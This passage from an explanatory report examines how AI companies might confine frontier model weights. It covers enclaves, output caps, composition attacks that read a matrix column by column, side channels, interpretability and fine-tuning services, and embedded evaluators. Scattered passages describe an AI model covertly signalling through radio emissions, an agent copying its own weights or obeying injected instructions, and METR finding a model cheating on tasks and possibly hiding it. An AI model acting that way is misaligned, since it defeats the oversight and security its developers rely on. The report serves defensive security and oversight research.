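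Intel and AMD both replied that their products aren't meant to withstand physical attacks. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD said it had no plans to provide a fix, and that there was no evidence anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. The researchers recommended software countermeasures but expected them to be expensive.

This leaves a gap in the protection Nvidia promises. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal and exclude only "sophisticated" ones. But the GPU relies on an Intel or AMD processor, whose maker excludes physical attacks altogether. The industrial spies at SL3 can easily afford an attack that costs less than $1,000.

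TEE.fail supports the critic's argument that a cloud company's staff could steal Anthropic's weights if they had enough time alone with a server. A TEE makes this harder, because stealing weights from an unprotected server might not require special equipment. But a company still has to control who can touch the machines. Thiergart and colleagues require tamper protection for the chip's processing cores and memory, and want at least two people with the highest clearance to be present wherever anyone can handle the hardware.

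### When permitted operations add up

Suppose an enclave allows three operations: loading a list of numbers, multiplying it by one of the model's matrices, and sending out a result. Answering a question requires all three, normally with many multiplications before any output. But someone could load the list (1, 0, 0, …), multiply once and send out the result, which is the first column of the matrix. By moving the 1 along the list, they could copy a 16,384-by-16,384 matrix in 16,384 rounds.

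Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack. Each operation is harmless on its own and has a valid signature, so a system that checks only signatures will allow it. They describe two possible remedies.

The first is to check the order of the operations as well. *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) builds this check into the firmware of an AI chip from the Chinese company Huawei. The model's owner encrypts the weights and the small programs that process them, then computes a cryptographic code that depends on the order of those programs. The server copies everything to the chip and asks it to start. The chip first cuts off the server's access to the relevant memory, then decrypts the weights only if the queued tasks match the approved programs in the approved order. It encrypts the answer before giving the server access to that part of the memory.

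Unlike Nvidia's design, this one doesn't require a TEE in the server's main processor. It added less than 1% to the running time in the two examples that Dhar and colleagues highlight. But they tested it only on models with at most 13 billion parameters and gave only an informal argument for its security. Running a frontier model requires many chips working together, and they don't show how to check the order of operations across them.

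The other remedy is to use the small set of larger, verified programs described earlier, which engineers call fused kernels. In the matrix example, the server could make the chip run the entire model but couldn't make it stop after one multiplication. Unlike the first remedy, this doesn't require the chip maker's help.

Thiergart and colleagues list the feasibility of both remedies as an open question for training, inference and research. Inference seems the easiest case because a model repeats almost the same calculations for every token, while researchers constantly change theirs. Even an approved sequence can return too much, for example if it ends by sending out all the logits, so either remedy still needs a cap on output.

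### What a sealed device for models would need

RAND's proposed hardware security module for machine learning would combine most of these protections in one device. There is no public sign that anyone has built one. Dhar and colleagues mention an HSM on their chip, but it stores encryption keys and not the model. Parts of the design do exist separately:

| What the device would have to do | Closest existing technology |
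|---|---|
| Hold a model with trillions of parameters | Nvidia's rack-scale TEE |
| Decrypt the weights only internally | Nvidia's GPUs; the Ascend-CC prototype |
| Allow only fixed operations in a fixed order | The Ascend-CC prototype, on one chip |
| Withstand someone opening it or probing it | HSMs for cryptographic keys |
| Limit how much its answers can reveal | A separate cap on the connection |

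The requirement to withstand physical attack may be the hardest to meet. A key-storing HSM can be a small sealed box that erases its keys when someone opens it, but a rack of 72 GPUs needs a lot of power and cooling, and technicians have to replace failed parts. Chip makers also have to plan security features years ahead, and Thiergart and colleagues weren't sure that suitable chips would be available in time for their target of 2028 or 2029.

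Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the best-known system of this general kind in everyday use. It runs AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, and it protects the user's data from Apple. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running software Apple has published for inspection can read it. Dhar and colleagues list the system as having secure startup and remote attestation. Nvidia says its GPUs will help Apple expand it. The model weights aren't the main secret here, because Apple controls both the model and the servers.

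In 2025, Anthropic published a design for confidential inference meant to protect both customers' data and the weights. Both stay encrypted until they reach a small trusted program, which passes them to the AI chip and accepts only approved software. The design is closer to what an enclave needs, but it is not a description of how Anthropic runs Claude.

Some companies already use TEEs to protect weights on customers' premises. Nvidia says that Dell and SpaceXAI run proprietary models this way on its Blackwell GPUs. The customer has unlimited physical access to the server, which the makers of the underlying processors exclude from their threat models.

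### Ways around the gateway

A cap on the main connection is useless if data can leave by another route. Karvonen gives the simple example of a hard drive going out of the front door. A company also has to account for these routes:

- Logs and error reports often go to a separate monitoring system. A program inside the enclave could write pieces of the weights into them, so they should count towards the cap. Apple allows only specific, predefined logs to leave its servers.
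- Backups contain the complete weights. If they leave the enclave, they are only as safe as the encryption keys and the place that stores them.
- Management networks let technicians control a server remotely through a small secondary computer with its own network connection. Nertney and Mandakolathur warn that the wrong person could get full access to the machine this way. In confidential mode, Nvidia's GPUs give this computer only basic information about their condition.
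- Maintenance brings people, laptops and replacement parts into the enclave. Nvidia disables a common hardware debugging port in confidential mode. It also disables the counters that measure a program's performance, but developers can turn these back on in a special mode, so the company has to make sure that nobody uses that mode with real weights.

Side channels can leak information without a cable. Electronic equipment gives off radio signals that depend on what it is doing, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary them to send messages. They require shielded racks that weaken signals between 1 kHz and 10 GHz by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, but they list the amount of shielding needed as an open question. They also require filtered power supplies, because changes in power use can carry information, and ban wireless devices,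 cameras and microphones. The timing of answers can carry information too, and a cap on bytes doesn't prevent this, but a gateway could reduce the leak by releasing answers at fixed intervals.

Most side channels are too slow to carry the weights, but even a slow one can leak an encryption key, because the key is very small. Someone with the key could decrypt any copy of the weights they had obtained, such as a backup or a disc being moved between enclaves. A company that relies on a cap should therefore keep even its encrypted copies inside the enclave where possible, and store their keys in ordinary HSMs.

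## Which research and engineering tasks seem to need the raw weights?

Popular debugging and interpretability software fits none of RAND's three alternatives for SL3, because it gives its users full access to the weights. An ordinary session in PyTorch, a widely used Python library for running and training models, shows how this happens. A line or two of code loads the model. Python then holds every matrix as a tensor, an array of numbers, and any code in the same process can read it. One more line saves a copy of everything:

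`torch.save(model.state_dict(), "copy.pt")`

A frontier model is too large for one chip, so many processes each hold a piece of it. But a researcher's script normally runs in all of them, and each process can save its own piece.

Interpretability researchers, who study how a model arrives at its answers, rely on hooks, small functions that PyTorch calls whenever a chosen layer runs, usually to copy the layer's activations. PyTorch passes each hook the layer itself along with its inputs and outputs, so a hook for recording activations can also read the weights. Like hooks, debuggers weren't designed to hide data from their users, who can pause a program and print any value in memory, including the weights.

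RAND's remark slightly overstates the problem. Two of RAND's alternatives let people run any code they like, including PyTorch with hooks and a debugger, either behind an output cap or in a closed room. The usual practice fails because researchers run this software on servers with fast network connections, so the company could often keep the software and change where it runs.

### Computing on the weights or moving them

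Some tasks need to compute on the weights. The program has to run where the weights are, but its result can be small, so an enclave can allow very complicated computation as long as the result fits under the output cap. Other tasks need the weights file to be sent to another site, which requires an exception to the cap.

This difference is hard to see in current practice. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own machines, including laptops. Redwood Research guesses, in *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, that 90% of the researchers at frontier companies who do fine-tuning run their scripts on machines with access to the weights. Neither claim comes from a survey, but both are consistent with Nevo's estimate that hundreds of people had access even at the most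 careful companies.

Redwood Research thinks that most research at AI companies could continue without direct access to the weights of dangerous models, and that much of it doesn't need those weights at all. People who work on pretraining mostly experiment with small models, and people who design optimisers, the rules by which training adjusts the weights, can do the same. Engineers who make models run faster can usually work with an early checkpoint that isn't very capable. Most fine-tuning research could use a service that runs the training remotely. Redwood says interpretability is the main kind of work that needs detailed access to a frontier model's weights, but even there, researchers mostly need to run computations on the weights rather than access them directly.

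### Repairing and changing a model

A loss spike is a sudden jump in a model's error during training. To find the cause, an engineer might check every matrix for invalid numbers and record its average, spread and largest value. For a model with 1,000 matrices, four numbers per matrix at 4 bytes each come to 16 KB. At RAND's example limit of 400 KB per hour, they would take under three minutes to leave the enclave. But if training took a step every ten seconds and the engineer wanted these numbers for every step, the output would be 14 times the limit. The company could store the full record inside the enclave, send out the numbers for every fifteenth step, and let the engineer request those for the steps around a spike.

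Many faults don't involve the values of the weights. InfoQ (2025) describes three overlapping bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4's requests in its worst hour. Another was a configuration mistake on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. The third, a fault in the compiler that translates code for those chips, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic published code examples illustrating a TPU-specific bug, so engineers could evidently show what was wrong without releasing Claude's weights.

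Quantising a model means rounding its weights to fewer bits. The program that does this has to read every weight, and it usually runs the model on sample text to see which rounding errors matter. The resulting weight file can stay in the enclave while only test scores leave. Redwood wasn't sure that researchers could do this work on weaker models, since they might need to test the final model that the company plans to release. The new file needs as much protection as the original, because a thief would have less compressing left to do.

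Claude runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and each type needs its own low-level software. Engineers can measure the speed of this software with random numbers in place of the weights. Random numbers are less useful for checking accuracy, because a real model may contain unusually large values that cause rounding problems, and a mixture-of-experts model may send tokens to different experts than it would with random weights. The final tests therefore have to use the real weights. These tests can run without moving the weights if the new chips are inside the enclave. If the chips are in the chip maker's laboratory, either the weights have to leave the enclave or the engineers have to use a less valuable model.

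Merging combines models that share an architecture, for example by averaging two fine-tuned versions:

*w* = ½ *w*₁ + ½ *w*₂

Merging two models is a trivial calculation, and only a report on how well the merged model works has to leave the enclave. But both sets of weights have to be in the same place. If they are in different enclaves, the rules of Thiergart and colleagues require someone to carry one set across on an encrypted disc. Editing a model is easier because a researcher can prepare a change to a matrix outside the enclave and send it in, since the cap applies only to data going out.

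### Studying weights and activations

Researchers sometimes analyse the weights directly, without running the model. They might calculate the singular values of a matrix to see how many independent directions matter in it. A 16,384-by-16,384 matrix takes up 537 MB at 16 bits per weight, while its singular values take up 66 KB at 4 bytes each. A model with two trillion weights would have about 7,500 such matrices. Sending out all their singular values at 400 KB per hour would take 51 days, while sending only the 100 largest from each matrix would take seven and a half hours. Researchers have to decide in advance which results to send out, which is hard when the goal is to find something unexpected.

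Activations can take up more space than the model. Many interpretability researchers train sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to describe each list of activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers then try to work out what concept each entry, or feature, stands for. Suppose someone wants to train one on the activations from a single layer for a billion tokens. With 16,384 numbers per token at 2 bytes each, the data come to:

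1,000,000,000 × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 33 TB

The activations take up 32 TB, eight times the 4 TB needed to store a two-trillion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight. Exporting them under the cap of 55 MB per day calculated earlier would take about 1,600 years. A commenter on Redwood's article calculated that a much smaller set, a million lists of 10,000 activations, takes up 20 GB, which would still use the entire cap for a year.

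The training therefore has to happen inside the enclave. The model can produce the activations a batch at a time, and the program can delete each batch once the autoencoder has trained on it, so nobody needs to store 33 TB. The finished autoencoder has to stay inside too. With a million features, it would need two matrices of 16 billion numbers each, or 66 GB in total. That is more than three years' output under the cap, and a reviewer would have trouble telling the file apart from a piece of the model.

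Descriptions of the features are small enough to export. A million descriptions of 100 bytes each come to 100 MB, or about two days' output. The texts that activate each feature most strongly would take up much more space, so researchers could look them up one feature at a time. At 4 KB per feature, someone who looked at 500 features in a day would need 2 MB. A probe, a simple classifier that detects one concept in the activations, can consist of 16,384 numbers, or 33 KB.

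Evaluators who test a model's answers need only the usual text interface. But a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, and Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to the model's internals to deal with this. For example, they may want to steer the model by adding a list of numbers to its activations while it runs. Steering and measuring the model can both happen where the weights are held, so evaluators don't need their own copy. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that outside groups have tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside protected GPU environments without seeing its weights. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that would give evaluators measurements of a model's internal calculations but not its weights.

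### When the file has to travel

A company that wants to run its model in a cloud partner's data centre, on a customer's premises or at a new site of its own has to copy the full weights there. It also has to copy them to keep a backup in another building.

These transfers are rare compared with research, so the company can use a slower procedure for them. It can require several people's approval, as RAND does for any copy, and attestation from the destination before it releases the key. Anthropic's design for confidential inference makes the procedure for supplying the model a separate component from the service that answers requests. The destination then needs its own enclave and cap, because the first enclave's limits no longer apply once the file leaves it.

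### What researchers give up

The rules that Thiergart and colleagues propose would ban interactive coding environments in a weight enclave. Many researchers work in notebooks, documents in which they run a few lines of code, look at the result and decide what to try next. In the enclave, they would have to finish a program and wait for someone to test and sign it before seeing any result. If a researcher normally changes a script 20 times a day and each review takes half an hour (invented figures), the reviews would add ten hours of waiting. RAND also wanted a security review before any sensitive action at SL3 and admitted that this might cause a significant delay.

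Companies can shorten the wait by approving flexible programs in advance. A reviewer could approve one program that accepts any layer, any text and a choice of statistics, which researchers could then run as often as they liked. This works well for familiar measurements but not for new ones. Researchers can also develop their code on a small model outside the company's systems and submit it once it works, although some faults might appear only in the full model.

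Programs that run on thousands of chips can also use up a quota by accident. If a job on 10,000 chips crashes and each chip produces a 5 KB error message, the messages total 50 MB, nearly a day's output under the 55 MB cap. Most of them will probably be identical, so the enclave should remove the duplicates before sending them. A scatter plot of a million points, at 8 bytes per point, would take 20 hours to send at 400 KB per hour. A random sample of 10,000 points would take 12 minutes and probably look much the same, though it might miss the few outliers the researcher was looking for.

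Researchers also lose some of the outside software they depend on. RAND recommends that code with access to the weights use as little external code as possible, and that any it does use be well established and highly trusted. One incident it cites is the December 2022 compromise of a package that PyTorch depended on. New interpretability tools often come from small research groups and rely on many other packages. Someone has to check all of this code and recheck it after every update, or else rewrite the parts the company needs.

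Some of the slowdown comes from the interpretability tools. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes tests by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. With interpretability hooks, the model ran 33–38% slower when the GPUs' confidential mode was on than when it was off. Normally, the CPU records the hundreds of instructions needed to produce a token and has the GPU replay them with a single command. A replay skips the hooks' Python code, so the hooking software turns this feature off. The CPU then sends each instruction separately, and confidential mode delays each one because it encrypts the connection between the CPU and the GPU.

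The figure of 33–38% leaves out the slowdown from turning off the replay feature. In one set of timings, a job that took 0.445 seconds with replay took 1.589 seconds without it, even with no hooks or encryption. Adding both raised the time to 2.168 seconds, almost five times the original. Most of that slowdown would also affect a researcher who used the same hooks on an unprotected server. McCann-Sayles and Verma, who work for a company that sells confidential computing, suggest turning off replay only for the layers with hooks, but Pour Demain hasn't tested this.

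There is little public evidence about how much these restrictions would slow down a whole company. One developer, writing online after about six years of work on an isolated military network, called it annoying but "doable". The developer advised AI companies to start early, while they can still allow exceptions such as working from home and solve problems one by one, because a company that waits for an emergency will just have to ban things. Someone else replied that isolation is a bigger burden now that programmers rely on AI tools, because each outside product would have to be installed inside the network, along with the computers to run it. AI companies can at least use their own models.

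Not everyone who works on security wants maximum isolation either. Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, said that dividing up information as strictly as secret US government programmes do would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. Moving the engineers to remote data centres wouldn't work, because they don't want to live in the desert. The SL5 Network includes remote offices for this reason.

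In 2025, Anthropic began requiring cryptographic signatures on code changes and extra reviews for some of them, and used Claude to help review routine changes. It said these controls didn't significantly slow engineering, but gave no measurements. They are also much looser than a ban on interactive coding, and Anthropic still listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps.

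Restricting what engineers can see can slow down repairs. Willison, in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that its privacy and security controls had kept engineers from seeing the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce bugs. Those controls protected users' data, not the weights, but an engineer who couldn't inspect a failing model's weights would have a similar problem.

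### Where AI agents should work

AI agents now write and run much of the code for this research. An agent consists of a model, which has to run where its weights are, and a workspace where it writes files and runs programs. The model and the workspace can be on opposite sides of the enclave's boundary.

Thiergart and colleagues put the workspace outside the enclave, on a confined part of the SL5 Network, where the agent's code can run without a full human review. To reduce traffic, the model could send out only a general plan for an experiment and leave the programming to a less capable model outside. This arrangement suits experiments on small models but not studies of a frontier model's weights, because the code for those studies has to run in the enclave and therefore needs testing and a signature.

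Agents can write code much faster than people can review it. If one agent submitted 200 short scripts per day and each review took ten minutes (invented figures), the company would need more than four full-time reviewers for that agent. The reviewers might also stop paying attention. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of its permission requests, and paid less attention to each request the more they saw. Many of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't show how many bad ones got through. But Anthropic concluded that it should put most of its effort into limiting what an agent can do, and tired reviewers probably wouldn't do better with code for an enclave.

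The company could have another AI check the code. Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may put text in code to mislead an AI reviewer, so this can't be the only protection.

The alternative is to put the agent's workspace inside the enclave and let it run any code behind a strict output cap, as RAND's alternative B allows at SL3. The agent could run hundreds of experiments, read the full results and send a person a short report. If it ran 500 experiments in a day and reported 10 KB on each, it would send out 5 MB. An agent outside would need far more data to do the same work. Nevo estimates that a person reads at about 100 bits per second, while a model that reads 5,000 tokens per second (an invented figure) takes in 80,000 bits per second.

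Agents might also cope with the delays better than people. An agent can work on something else while it waits for a signature, and it can readily write extra code to shrink a result before sending it.

However, an agent inside the enclave has the same access as a human insider and can act much faster. It might follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in its data, or try to copy its own weights. Thiergart argued in 2025 that companies should treat AI models as a new type of insider threat. The SL5 draft lists this threat and notes that many defenses against foreign states would also help. It leaves to later versions any measures aimed specifically at misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Redwood Research recommends giving agents the same restricted interfaces as people wherever possible. If a tenth of the research still needed direct access to the weights,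 the security team could then concentrate on that tenth.

For most tasks, then, the cap matters less than the speed at which people can get new code into the enclave:

| Task | What it reads | What must leave | Design that allows it | What researchers lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a numerical fault or loss spike | Weights, activations and gradients | Statistics and short error messages | Any code behind a cap; reviewed functions for routine checks | An interactive debugger, if all code needs a signature |
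| Quantising | All the weights, and activations on sample text | Test scores | A reviewed program, or any code behind a cap | Quick trials of new outside tools |
| Porting to new chips | Random numbers or an early checkpoint at first, then the real weights | Timings and error measurements | Any code behind a cap, with the chips inside | Final tests in the chip maker's laboratory |
| Merging or editing | All the weights of each model | Test scores | A reviewed program in one enclave | Easy merging of models from different sites |
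| Analysing weights directly | All the weights | Selected statistics | Any code behind a cap, or a closed room | Free browsing of the results from a desk outside |
| Training a sparse autoencoder | Activations, often more data than the model itself | Descriptions of features | Training inside, behind a cap | Private copies of the activations and the autoencoder |
| Evaluating answers | The model's text output | Answers or scores | The ordinary text interface | Very little |
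| Evaluating internals | Activations, sometimes with changes while the model runs | Scores and selected measurements | Reviewed functions behind a cap | Speed, and some freedom to invent tests |
| Delivering the model to a partner or customer | The complete file | The complete file, encrypted | A separately approved transfer to another enclave | Quick delivery, and the first enclave's protection |

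## Have researchers managed to study models without holding the weights?

University researchers already run experiments on the internals of models hosted on somebody else's servers. The best-documented system for this is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service based at Northeastern University and funded by the US National Science Foundation. Its users write experiments with the Python library NNsight.

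Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues built NNsight and NDIF because few academics have the machines to run the largest models. For their 2024 paper describing the two systems, *NNsight and NDIF*, they reviewed 184 papers on the internals of language models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on the MMLU exam. By 2024 the median downloadable model was about ten times the size of the median model researchers studied.

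### How NNsight sends an experiment to the model

As Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe it, a remote experiment works like this:

1. The user's computer downloads an outline of the model, which gives the shape of every matrix but none of the numbers.
2. The user writes ordinary PyTorch code that refers to points inside the model, such as the input to one matrix in layer 16. Nothing runs yet. NNsight records the operations as an "intervention graph", which shows where the experiment reads from the model's calculation and where it writes to it.
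3. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, which already has the model loaded. A large model is spread over many GPUs, each of which gets the whole graph.
4. The servers run the model and carry out the user's operations at the right points along the way.
5. NDIF returns only the values that the user marked with the command `.save()`.

In one example, the user gives Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three of the numbers entering a matrix to 10. The model then produces "lie" instead of "truth".

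The example would need a small change to work well under an output cap. It saves the model's complete logits, and the user's computer then picks the most likely token. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so at 16 bits per logit, the logits take up 256 KB per prompt token, or more than 1 MB in all. At RAND's example rate of 400 KB per hour, they would take over two and a half hours to arrive. If the user moved one line of code so that the server picked the token, the result would be a few bytes.

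### What remote access costs

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching, a common experiment. The researcher copies some of the model's activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another, then checks whether the answer changes. This helps show which part of the model is responsible for the answer.

Running NNsight locally was about as fast as using three other libraries. On Llama 3.1 8B, a batch of 32 examples took 0.335 seconds with NNsight and 0.332 to 0.352 seconds with the others, so recording the experiment as a graph adds very little time. Running NNsight remotely on NDIF added a communication delay that was roughly the same for all model sizes. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, remote users saved more time by not having to load the model than they lost to the delay. The saving would matter less to someone with suitable hardware who loads a model once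 and experiments on it all day.

A comparison with Petals, which spreads a model over volunteers' computers, is more relevant to output caps. To change activations, a Petals user has to receive them, edit them and send them back. NDIF makes the change on the server and can return just a score. The two systems were about equally fast at ordinary inference, but NDIF was much faster at patching.

The difference would be far larger under a strict cap, such as 400 KB per hour. If the 32 prompts have 15 tokens each and the model has a width of 16,384, one layer's activations take up about 16 MB. Sending them out would take 39 hours, while sending 32 scores of 4 bytes each would take about a second.

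### What people use it for

NDIF lists Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J and an image generator called FLUX.1-Schnell. Researchers can also request other open models, including checkpoints from partway through training. NDIF recommends developing an experiment on a small model locally, then running the same code on a large one remotely. In October 2025, it opened a public test of Workbench, which lets people explore Llama 3.1 405B without writing code. Good First Issue's *ndif-team repositories* shows updates to both the server and the library in May 2026.

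It is harder to say how much published research has depended on the remote service. NDIF's posts highlight studies such as one on how models handle words that span several tokens. But NNsight also runs on a researcher's own machine, so a paper that used it may have used local weights.

### Would it keep a secret?

NDIF's main safeguards protect its users from each other. Experiments can't permanently change the shared model, because users work with a copy of the parameters. Users also need permission from a model's provider to use that model. But these measures don't hide the weights, and the project page for *NNsight and NDIF* lists access to model parameters among the library's features.

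Removing that feature wouldn't be enough. In the "truth" example, the user overwrites three of the 14,336 numbers that enter a matrix. Someone who overwrote all of them could use the composition attack described earlier to read the matrix one column at a time, using only operations that researchers use every day. With a long enough prompt, they could set a different input at every token and get the whole 117 MB matrix in one request. With a cap of 400 KB per hour, extracting the matrix would take 12 days, and it makes up less than 1% of a fairly small model.

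None of this harms NDIF, because the weights of the models it hosts are already public. For the same reason, NDIF's record provides little evidence of how well such an interface would resist a thief. The graph is still a useful idea for an enclave, because a server can inspect a list of operations more easily than an arbitrary program. But NNsight supports all 217 of PyTorch's basic tensor operations, and a filter strict enough to block every harmful combination would probably block a lot of research too.

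By 2021, Anthropic had a tool for remote research on its own closed models called Garçon, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe as letting its researchers inspect and modify large models on a remote cluster. Users could run any code, so it wasn't safe for them to share one running copy of a model, and each needed a separate one. Garçon shows that researchers at a frontier company could study models remotely, although the code they ran could also read the weights.

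Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that their system could technically work with closed models, and they encourage companies to offer it. In a convincing security test, a company would put a secret model behind such an interface, cap the interface's output, and pay a skilled team to try to get the weights out. No company is known to have run such a test.

### Training a model through a few calls

Fine-tuning services face the extra problem that their users need to change the model. Tinker, a service from the American AI company Thinking Machines, splits the work between two places. The user's script runs on an ordinary computer and controls the data, the loss function and the training loop. Tinker runs the model on its own GPUs, and the choice includes models as large as Qwen 235B. The script mostly uses these calls:

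| Call | What Tinker does | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| `forward_backward` | Runs the model on a batch, then computes the gradients and keeps them | The loss and related results |
| `optim_step` | Uses the stored gradients to update the adapter | Confirmation |
| `sample` | Runs the trained model | Text, as tokens |
| `save_state` and `load_state` | Stores the training state or restores it | A way to refer to the saved state |

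Unlike RAND's fine-tuning functions, Tinker doesn't have to send gradients to the user. The code in Thinking Machines' *Tinker Cookbook* trains a LoRA adapter and then gets a "sampling client", a connection to the trained model. An enclave that keeps adapters inside could work the same way.

Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* explains that users can pick a standard loss by name or supply almost any differentiable formula of their own. The second option sounds like the one RAND warned about, in which a caller's loss function reads out the weights. Tinker avoids this by running the formula on the user's computer. Tinkex's *Custom Loss Training*, the documentation for an independent program that copies the official one's behaviour, gives the steps:

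1. The service runs the model and returns the log-probability, ℓ, that it gave to each token in the user's data.
2. The user's computer calculates the loss, *L*, and how much it would change if each log-probability changed slightly, ∂*L*/∂ℓ.
3. The user's computer sends these numbers back, and the service uses them as multipliers in an ordinary training step.

This works because of the chain rule. For any weight *w* in the adapter:

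∂*L*/∂*w* = Σ (∂*L*/∂ℓᵢ) × (∂ℓᵢ/∂*w*)

The user supplies the first factor for each token *i* and the service computes the second. Suppose someone wants a token's log-probability to be −1 and uses the loss (ℓ + 1)². If the model currently gives −3, the first factor is −4, so the service pushes the log-probability up four times as hard as it would in ordinary training, without needing the loss formula.

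This requires an extra forward pass but returns far less data. At 4 bytes per token, the log-probabilities for a million tokens total 4 MB, which would take ten hours to send at 400 KB per hour, compared with nearly 19 years for RAND's functions. Log-probabilities can still reveal a model's last layer, as explained earlier, so the service would also need a cap.

Researchers also have less choice of loss function. A loss that depends only on log-probabilities can't penalise large weights or train the model towards a particular pattern of activations. The service would have to add and check each of these options itself.

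Tinker trained only adapters at first. Its calls don't prevent full fine-tuning, which Thinking Machines listed as a future feature. Together AI's *API Reference* describes a server with similar calls that can train either an adapter or all of a model's weights, and Fireworks AI has adopted Tinker's calls, including custom losses. Several companies sell this kind of access, which suggests that customers find it practical. But the models named in Thinking Machines' documentation are open, so these services, like NDIF, haven't had to keep weights secret.

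### The case for letting auditors see inside

For years, outside auditors have asked for more than text access to closed models. In 2022, Toby Shevlane proposed "structured access", in which developers control how people use a model without handing it over. In 2023, Bucknall and Trager called for research interfaces that show more than commercial ones. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) presents NDIF as a response to the drawbacks of both closed models and published weights.

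*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) makes the best-known argument that auditors can miss serious problems if they can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. Gradients make it much easier to find inputs that cause a model to misbehave, and fine-tuning can bring out abilities that the model's refusals hide. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see documents, code and training data. They thought companies could limit leaks through technical, physical and legal safeguards, so auditors wouldn't necessarily need their own copy of the weights.

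For a long time companies mostly gave evaluators better versions of the text interface. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists early checkpoints, models with fewer safeguards and, for some groups, the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before an answer). In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, got API access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version without safeguards, and the raw chain of thought for its tests (METR, 2026).

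That was enough to find a lot of cheating. METR estimates how long a human would need to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. But METR worried that later models might learn to hide their misbehaviour better. It wrote that a traditional pre-release test could not rule this out, because doing so would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

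In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* went further. It argued that testing a finished model couldn't have caught problems such as the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked a website that hosts AI models, because that incident arose much earlier in development. Apollo wanted evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

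### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR was getting "employee-like access". According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few categories, including details of model architecture.

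This arrangement gives METR as much access to model internals as the risk teams' tools allow, which could be anything from text to activations. Its first major result, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and depended more on information about the company than on model internals. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A weight enclave wouldn't remove that conflict, because the sensitive material was research knowledge rather than weights.

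OpenAI's Sam Altman had also promised "employee-like access" in September. The programme in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, divides the work among four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's terms for each:

| Assessor | Access to models | Other access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected released and unreleased models, and training checkpoints | Training data, records of changes to training, monitoring systems, some researchers |
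| METR | Sampling from checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with the raw chain of thought | Selected internal tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | Analysis of model internals with Goodfire's own platform | Work with OpenAI's researchers on monitoring and debugging training |

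Only Goodfire's assignment clearly goes beyond text. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so this is the clearest example of a commercial service working on the internals of a closed frontier model. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. The arrangement therefore shows that an outside company can do interpretability research on a closed model, but it is much weaker evidence that independent auditors can.

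The access is also temporary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will have six weeks on site and that their access is "not comparable" to an employee's. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides. They can't publish results about unreleased OpenAI models, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will see the full report.

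Critics focused on the assessors' access to employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A better technical interface to the weights wouldn't satisfy these critics, because employees can point out problems that an outsider wouldn't think to look for.

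OpenAI says in its general description that assessors get access to "model checkpoints", which could mean the files or just a way to run them. METR's terms are clearer because they include sampling. The difference matters because an evaluator who can read the files is another insider. By Nevo's rough calculation, six more people, each of whom a company is 98% sure it can trust, would add an 11% chance of a leak. If evaluators can only run approved experiments under a cap, the company can give them much deeper access to the model without taking on that risk.

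## Can weights stay confined while a model is being trained?

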